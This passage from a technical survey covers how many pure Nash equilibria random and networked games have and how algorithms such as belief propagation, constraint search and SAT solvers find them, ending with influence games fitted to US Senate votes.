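- If D is at least (2 + ε)·ln n for a constant ε > 0, the number of equilibria tends to a *Poisson distribution* with mean 1. The probability of exactly k equilibria is then 1/(e·k!), so at least one exists with probability 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

Adding links therefore first destroys equilibria and later brings them back. The table shows the two transitions for a million players, where ½·ln n is 6.9 and 2·ln n is 27.6. An isolated pair is two linked players with no other neighbours, and there are about n·(D/2)·e^(−2D) such pairs.

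| Average neighbours D | Isolated pairs | Of these, playing matching pennies | Chance of an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 0.6 | about 54% |
| 1 | 68,000 | 8,500 | almost none |
| 5 | 114 | 14 | almost none |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | not covered by the theorems |
| 30 | almost none | almost none | about 63% |

Isolated pairs disappear at about ½·ln n, which is where the proof of non-existence stops. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open what happens between ½·ln n and 2·ln n, and ask whether these pairs are the last obstacles to equilibrium to disappear or larger ones persist longer.

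The Poisson distribution describes how many of a set of rare, nearly independent events occur, and here each event is a particular profile being an equilibrium. The events for two profiles are independent unless some player's neighbours make the same choices in both. If the two profiles are random, this happens for a player with d neighbours with probability 2⁻ᵈ. If everyone has d neighbours, the expected number of such players is n·2⁻ᵈ, which is small once d exceeds log₂ n, or 1.44·ln n. On a random network where players have D neighbours on average, some have far fewer, which raises the average of 2⁻ᵈ to e^(−D/2). The expected number is then n·e^(−D/2), which is small only once D exceeds 2·ln n.

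For a fixed network, the corresponding theorem requires every small group of k players to have together at least (1 + ε)·k·log₂ n neighbours. The complete network easily meets this condition, and the Poisson limit was already known for it.

### One-way influence

The answer changes if links run one way. In *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections*, Marcus, Turner and colleagues (2026) study random directed networks in which each unit has C inputs on average and a uniformly random rule. These are random two-strategy games, except that a unit may also influence itself.

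An undirected edge is a directed cycle of length two. The number of these cycles grows in proportion to n in a sparse undirected network, but stays at about C²/2 in the random directed network. If C < 2, almost every player's choice is the same in all equilibria, and only short cycles can leave choices undetermined. Once the inputs from outside a cycle are fixed, each player on it ignores the previous player with probability ½, copies them with probability ¼, and does the opposite with probability ¼. If at least one player ignores the previous player, the cycle has one equilibrium. Otherwise, it has two when the number of players doing the opposite is even and none when it is odd. The total number of equilibria is therefore either 0 or a power of two.

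There are on average C^ℓ/ℓ cycles of length ℓ, and each rules out an equilibrium with probability 2^(−ℓ−1). Multiplying over all lengths gives Marcus and colleagues' result that an equilibrium exists with probability √(1 − C/2). In a game, nobody influences themselves, and leaving out cycles of length one changes this to

e^(C/4)·√(1 − C/2).

This is 91% at C = 1, 73% at C = 1.5 and 36% at C = 1.9, and it falls to zero at C = 2. Above C = 2 the exact probability is unknown, but it is at least 1 divided by the average squared number of equilibria. That average is finite, so the probability stays above zero. At C = 3, the probability is at least 19% in the model, while an undirected random network with an average of three neighbours almost never has an equilibrium.

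For the best-shot game, another of their examples, their method gives an average of e^w/(1 + w) equilibria on a random directed network if we again exclude self-influence. Here w solves w·e^w = C. The average is about 1.1 at C = 1 and 1.4 at C = 3, regardless of the number of towns.

### More strategies

If each player has α strategies instead of two, the probability that a player's d neighbours make the same choices in two random profiles is α⁻ᵈ instead of 2⁻ᵈ. With more strategies, whether one profile is an equilibrium is therefore more nearly independent of whether another is. Ismaili and colleagues prove that, on any fixed connected network, the distribution of the number of equilibria approaches the Poisson distribution as α grows. Their version of the condition for fixed networks replaces log₂ n with the base-α logarithm of n.

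They also estimated the probability of an equilibrium from 200 random games per case:

| Network and strategies | 4 players | 12 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 6 strategies | 63% | 50% | 33% |
| Ring, 18 strategies | 63% | 67% | 58% |
| Path, 6 strategies | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Path, 18 strategies | 69% | 60% | 51% |

Sampling error is about ±3 percentage points. Long paths are less likely than long rings to have a pure equilibrium because each end player has only one neighbour. On square grids, the probability of a pure equilibrium falls with size if players have two strategies, but with four it seemed to stay near 63% at the sizes tested. For any fixed number of strategies, the probability must eventually fall to zero on rings and grids, because each pair of neighbours has a fixed chance of being a certificate that no pure equilibrium exists, but the decline is much slower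 with more strategies.

### Ties and related payoffs

Ties make equilibria far more common. Let τ be the probability that two payoffs are equal. With two strategies, a player strictly prefers to switch with probability (1 − τ)/2, so a profile is an equilibrium with probability ((1 + τ)/2)ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ profiles, so the average number of equilibria is (1 + τ)ⁿ on any network. If each payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, τ is ½, and a game with 100 players has about 4 × 10¹⁷ equilibria on average.

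For the complete network, *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of equilibria is almost always close to this average. Its deviations are of order (1 + τ)^(n/2) and follow a normal distribution in the limit. The result does not carry over to sparse networks. If the network is fifty separate pairs with payoffs drawn from the same distribution, each pair plays matching pennies with probability 1/128, so the game has no equilibrium about a third of the time, even though the average is just as large.

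The average number of equilibria also changes if the players' payoffs are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two-player games in which each player has m strategies. If both players always get the same payoff, the average is m²/(2m − 1), or about 5.3 for ten strategies. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, it is (m!)²/(2m − 1)!, or about 0.0001 for ten strategies.

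### Do players find the equilibria?

Even if a random game has an equilibrium, players who keep switching to best responses may not reach it. They can enter a *trap*, a set of profiles they cannot leave by switching to best responses. Most results on this question cover only the complete network.

Amiet and colleagues proved that when many players, each with two strategies, move one at a time in random order, play almost always reaches an equilibrium if 0 < τ < 0.68. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) extended this to every τ between 0 and 1. Traps become more common as τ rises, but play still reaches an equilibrium before a trap.

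*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers n-player games that have no payoff ties and at least one equilibrium. If the number of strategies is small relative to √(n/ln n), then in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games, best responses can lead from any non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium. If each player in each round either switches to a best response or, with some fixed probability, stays put, play in such a game eventually settles at an equilibrium. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

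The number of players matters more than the number of strategies. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) show in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that as the number of strategies grows without limit, the fraction of games that lack this property tends to 100% for two players, 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four. The order of moves also matters, as Karelas and colleagues cite work showing that in large games play rarely reaches an equilibrium if the players take turns in a fixed order.

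Sparse networks are less favourable to convergence. When all units update at once on the random directed networks of Marcus and colleagues, all but a few settle if C < 2. If C > 2, a constant fraction keep changing indefinitely. Their simulations with 1,500 units at C = 3 never reached a fixed point, although such networks can have one.

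## What can be done on large networks with many cycles?

The exact methods need tables small enough to fill in. On a random network where everyone has three or more neighbours, the treewidth usually grows in proportion to the number of players. With ten thousand players, some bag then holds hundreds of them, and no computer could list all their combinations of strategies. Some alternative methods always give the right answer but can take exponential time, while others are fast but can give a wrong answer or no answer.

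### Removing players one at a time

*Multi-Agent Algorithms for Solving Graphical Games* (Vickrey and Koller, 2002) tests two methods. The first removes players one by one, merging all the tables that involve the removed player into a single table for the others. The entries are *regrets*, where a player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategies. For each combination of the others' choices, the method picks the removed player's strategy that minimizes the largest regret. The number left at the end is 0 exactly when the game has a pure equilibrium.

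In Vickrey and Koller's main test, landowners on both sides of a road each build a park, a shop or houses, and their payoffs depend on what is built next door and opposite. With 200 landowners, the method found an equilibrium in about a second. A general-purpose package that ignored the network and looked for mixed equilibria took two and a half hours for six players. The road is long but narrow, so the merged tables stay small. Vickrey and Koller also tried 1,000 rings of 20 players with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Only 23.9% had a pure equilibrium, but 95% had a profile in which nobody could gain more than 0.1 by switching.

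On wide networks the merged tables become too large, so the second method, hill climbing, avoids them. It starts from random mixed strategies and repeatedly changes one player's strategy in the way that lowers total regret most. Each step uses only the tables of that player and the players they influence, so the width does not matter. However, the method can get stuck at a profile that is not an equilibrium. On the road with 200 landowners, it stopped after 10 to 15 seconds with a largest regret between 0.01 and 0.04, where payoffs ranged from 0 to 2.

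### Deleting rows and searching

The join-tree algorithm deletes rows that have no match in a neighbouring table. The same deletions are valid on networks with cycles, but they may leave rows that belong to no equilibrium. Suppose four or more players form a ring, and each wants to copy the player before them, except one who wants to do the opposite. This game has no equilibrium. Each player's table covers the player and both neighbours, and starts with four best-response rows. The deletions leave two rows in every table and then stop, because each of these rows has a match on both sides.

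A search can settle whether an equilibrium exists. It fixes one player's choice, which causes further deletions around the ring until some table is empty. It then tries the player's other choice, which also empties a table, so there is no equilibrium. One cycle takes two attempts, but with many interlocking cycles the number of attempts can double with each further player whose choice the search has to fix.

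*Constraint Satisfaction Algorithms for Graphical Games* (Soni, Singh and Wellman, 2007) combines pruning and search in an algorithm called PureProp. In each player's payoff table, PureProp keeps only the rows in which that player is within ε of a best response. It then repeatedly deletes rows that match no remaining row in a neighbor's table until no more can be deleted. Finally, it searches the remaining rows, starting with the players who have the fewest. It can find every pure profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, or stop after the first. In the worst case, the search is exhaustive.

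The search was tested on a game in which people decide whether to go to a party, depending on which acquaintances go and on a private cost. A strategy is a cut-off for that cost, rounded finely enough to guarantee that an approximate equilibrium exists. The time to find one approximate equilibrium grew about linearly with the number of players on rings, trees, grids and rings with extra links. Skipping the deletions made the search much slower on rings, but made little difference on grids with fewer than 100 players. The party game is easier than the worst case. If FPT ≠ W[1], linear growth cannot hold for all payoffs on grids, because grids have unbounded treewidth.

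Another option is to translate the game into a logical formula and run a standard satisfiability solver. Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2007), in *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, did this with the solver MiniSat. Their formula has one clause for each combination of a player's and its neighbours' strategies in which the player is not best-responding. A game with 100 players, each with six neighbours and two strategies, has 100 × 64 = 6,400 clauses.

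They solved 4,000 random games for each setting and recorded how often an equilibrium existed, but not how long the search took. They started with rings of up to 100 players, each linked to the six nearest others, and moved some of the links to random places. The more links they moved, the more games had an equilibrium, and moving 30% gave most of the increase. Moving links at random also tends to raise the treewidth, which makes decomposition less useful.

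If the formula requires each player to choose exactly one strategy, its satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the equilibria. A *model counter*, a program that counts satisfying assignments, could therefore count the equilibria from the same formula.

### Passing messages around cycles

*Belief propagation* takes the counting recursion for trees and runs it on any network. As Daskalakis points out, one can apply it to a game by way of the Markov random field described earlier. Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2011), in *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, write the equations directly in terms of best responses. Each player i sends each neighbour j a small table, or *message*, with an entry for every pair of choices by i and j:

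m(i→j)(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∝ Σ Iᵢ · Π m(k→i)(xₖ, xᵢ).

The sum is over the choices of i's other neighbours k, and the product is over those neighbours. Iᵢ is 1 if xᵢ is a best response and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means that the entries are rescaled to add up to 1. The players start with arbitrary messages and update them until the messages stop changing.

The messages then give an estimate of the logarithm of the number of equilibria, which physicists call the *entropy*:

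S = Σ ln Zᵢ − Σ ln Zᵢⱼ.

The first sum is over players and the second is over links. Zᵢ is the sum, over all choices in i's group, of Iᵢ times the product of all messages to i. Zᵢⱼ is the sum of the product of the two messages on the link between i and j.

For the best-shot game on the path A-B-C-D, the players' factors are 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, and the links' factors are 3/8, 1/3 and 3/8. The product of the players' factors is 9/64 and that of the links' factors is 3/64. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of 3, the exact number of equilibria. The method is exact on every tree, for the same reason as the counting recursion. On a network with cycles, two neighbours may also be connected by another route, and the equations don't account for that connection.

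The error in this estimate can be large or small. For the best-shot game on a ring of n towns, the estimate is ρⁿ, with ρ ≈ 1.3247 as before. On a ring of four towns, it gives 3.08, but the game has only two equilibria. On a ring of ten or more, rounding the estimate gives the exact number, because the influence of one town on another fades with distance.

In the ring of copiers with one contrarian, influence never fades. Only messages that give both strategies equal weight satisfy the equations, and they produce an estimate of one equilibrium, although there are none. Messages that start with unequal weights never converge, because the two weights swap on each trip round the ring. If every player is a copier, the equal-weight messages again produce an estimate of one, but there are two equilibria.

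A network with many cycles provides a harder test. In the best-shot game with four neighbours per player, a message has three non-zero entries: u if only the sender provides, v if neither does, and w if only the receiver does. The update is

u ← w³, v ← (u + v)³ − v³, w ← (u + v)³.

The solution has u : v : w ≈ 0.493 : 0.773 : 1. It gives S ≈ 0.2475 per player, or about 141 equilibria for 20 players, with 6.2 providers on average. The earlier random network of 20 players with four links each has 128 equilibria, with 6.1 providers on average. If all players update at once, the messages oscillate around the solution, but averaging each new message with the old one makes them settle.

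### When the equilibria form clusters

Belief propagation assumes that distant players' choices are almost unrelated. This fails when the equilibria split into *clusters*, groups so far apart that moving between them means changing a large share of the players' choices at once. Physicists then add a second level of equations. Each solution of the belief propagation equations represents one cluster, and the second level describes how the messages vary between clusters. *Survey propagation* is a simplified version of this method.

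Ramezanpour and colleagues tested both levels on random networks in which each player has three neighbours and two strategies. With independent random payoffs, belief propagation produced contradictory messages unless players accepted a sizeable regret, which had to increase with the size of the network. This is correct, since large sparse random games almost never have an equilibrium.

They then hid an equilibrium in each game by choosing a random profile and swapping payoffs to make it one. This creates exponentially many others. If two neighbours both switch actions, the new profile is an equilibrium when they and their four other neighbours are still best-responding. On a network without short cycles, this has probability 1/64. With 100,000 players there are 150,000 links, and so about 2,300 such pairs. Well over a thousand of these pairs are far enough apart to switch independently,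 so the game has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equilibria.

To find a single equilibrium, Ramezanpour and colleagues gradually strengthen each player's preference for the strategy that the messages already favour, until every choice is definite. This reinforced version easily found typical equilibria in games with a hidden equilibrium. To look for the best equilibria, they also weighted them by total payoff. On a network of 100,000 players, the messages stopped converging once the weight on payoffs passed a critical value, and the second level of equations indicated that only a few clusters mattered there.

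The same methods extend to payoffs that also depend on the average choice of the whole population. Ramezanpour and colleagues fix the average, solve the resulting local game, and adjust the average until it matches the players' choices. In a best-shot game, players who repeatedly switched to best responses easily reached an equilibrium when there was an added reward for siding with the majority, but did not settle when the reward was for siding with the minority.

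Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (*Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, 2009) studied how the number of best-shot equilibria on random networks depends on the share of players who provide. Finding an equilibrium with the fewest or the most providers is NP-hard. Belief propagation worked for low shares of providers but became unstable for high ones. With three neighbours per player, the equilibria split into many clusters at low shares, while at high shares a few clusters contained nearly all of them. Dall'Asta and colleagues also tried survey propagation and criticised its results.

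Greedy algorithms, which let players provide one at a time wherever they can, quickly found equilibria in which the share of players who provide was close to the most common one. Random search and belief propagation reached more extreme shares, though each algorithm had its own limit. These results rely on physicists' methods and are not fully proven. One rigorous check is a bound that Dall'Asta and colleagues credit to Moon and Moser. No network of n players has more than 3^(n/3) best-shot equilibria, and a network of separate triangles has exactly that many.

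### Players whose choice is already settled

The economist Michael Leung's algorithm for games on networks relies on players with a *dominant strategy*, one that is strictly best whatever the neighbours do. Such a player makes the same choice in every equilibrium. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fix the choice of every player who has a dominant strategy.
2. Delete these players and put their choices into their neighbours' payoff tables.
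3. Solve each connected part of the remaining network separately.

The result is exact. Combining one equilibrium from each part gives an equilibrium of the whole game, so the total number of equilibria is the product of the numbers for the parts. If any part has no equilibrium, the whole game has none.

How much this helps depends on how strongly players influence each other. Suppose that choosing 1 instead of 0 gains a player θ times the share of neighbours who choose 1, plus a personal term drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, with θ at most 1. The player is undecided only if the personal term lies between −θ and 0, which happens with probability θ/2. On a large random network with an average of four neighbours, an undecided player has 2θ undecided neighbours on average. If θ is below ½, the undecided players form small groups, and the size of the largest grows like log n. Almost all of these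 groups are trees, so the join-tree algorithm solves them quickly. If θ is above ½, one group contains a fixed fraction of all the players and the method becomes impractical.

In the best-shot game with 0 < c < 1, no town with a neighbour has a dominant strategy, so the algorithm doesn't fix any town's strategy. If c were above 1 for some towns, they would never provide, and deleting them could split the network.

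### Votes in the US Senate

Irfan and Ortiz computed all the equilibria of linear influence games whose weights and thresholds they fitted to the votes of US senators. In these games, a player's best response depends on whether the weighted votes of others exceed a threshold. The game for the 101st Congress has 100 players and 936 arcs, and the one for the 110th has 762 arcs.

The search fixes the senators' votes one at a time, starting with the senator who influences the most others. At each later step, it picks the senator with the strongest influence on a senator whose vote is already fixed. After fixing each vote, it computes the highest and lowest total influence that each of the fixed senators could still receive. If a fixed vote cannot be a best response anywhere in that range, the search abandons the branch.

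Another method finds a set of senators whose removal disconnects the network, treats these senators as indifferent, and lists the equilibria of each piece with them included. It then combines equilibria from different pieces in which these senators act the same way, and checks whether each combination is an equilibrium of the original game. This finds every equilibrium. Ignoring some of the links between the pieces makes the method faster, but may miss some equilibria.

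| Congress | Arcs | Equilibria | Smallest group found that forces a unanimous yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101st | 936 | 143,601 | 5 senators |
| 110th | 762 | 310,608 | 6 senators |

For the 110th Congress, the search alone took about 15 hours on a quad-core desktop computer, and splitting the network reduced this to about seven. Listing the equilibria is feasible only because these games have so few among their 2¹⁰⁰ profiles. The best-shot game on a ring of 100 towns has about five million times as many equilibria as the game for the 110th Congress.

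The last column gives the number of senators whose yes votes leave a unanimous yes vote as the only equilibrium. Irfan and Ortiz found these groups with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the senator whose vote rules out the most other equilibria, and confirmed that five is the smallest possible group for the 101st Congress. In the game for the 110th, 15,595 equilibria, about 5%, have the 60 yes votes needed to end a filibuster, a speech that blocks a bill.

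The search was also run on random influence games with 25 players, where each possible arc was present with probability ½. When all the weights were −1, the games had about 195 equilibria on average among 33.5 million profiles. When positive and negative weights were equally likely, about 5% of the games had no equilibrium.

The counts for Congress describe the fitted games, and real votes need not be equilibria of them. In a similar game fitted to nine Supreme Court justices, 589 of the 971 recorded votes from 1994 to 2004 (about 61%) are equilibria.
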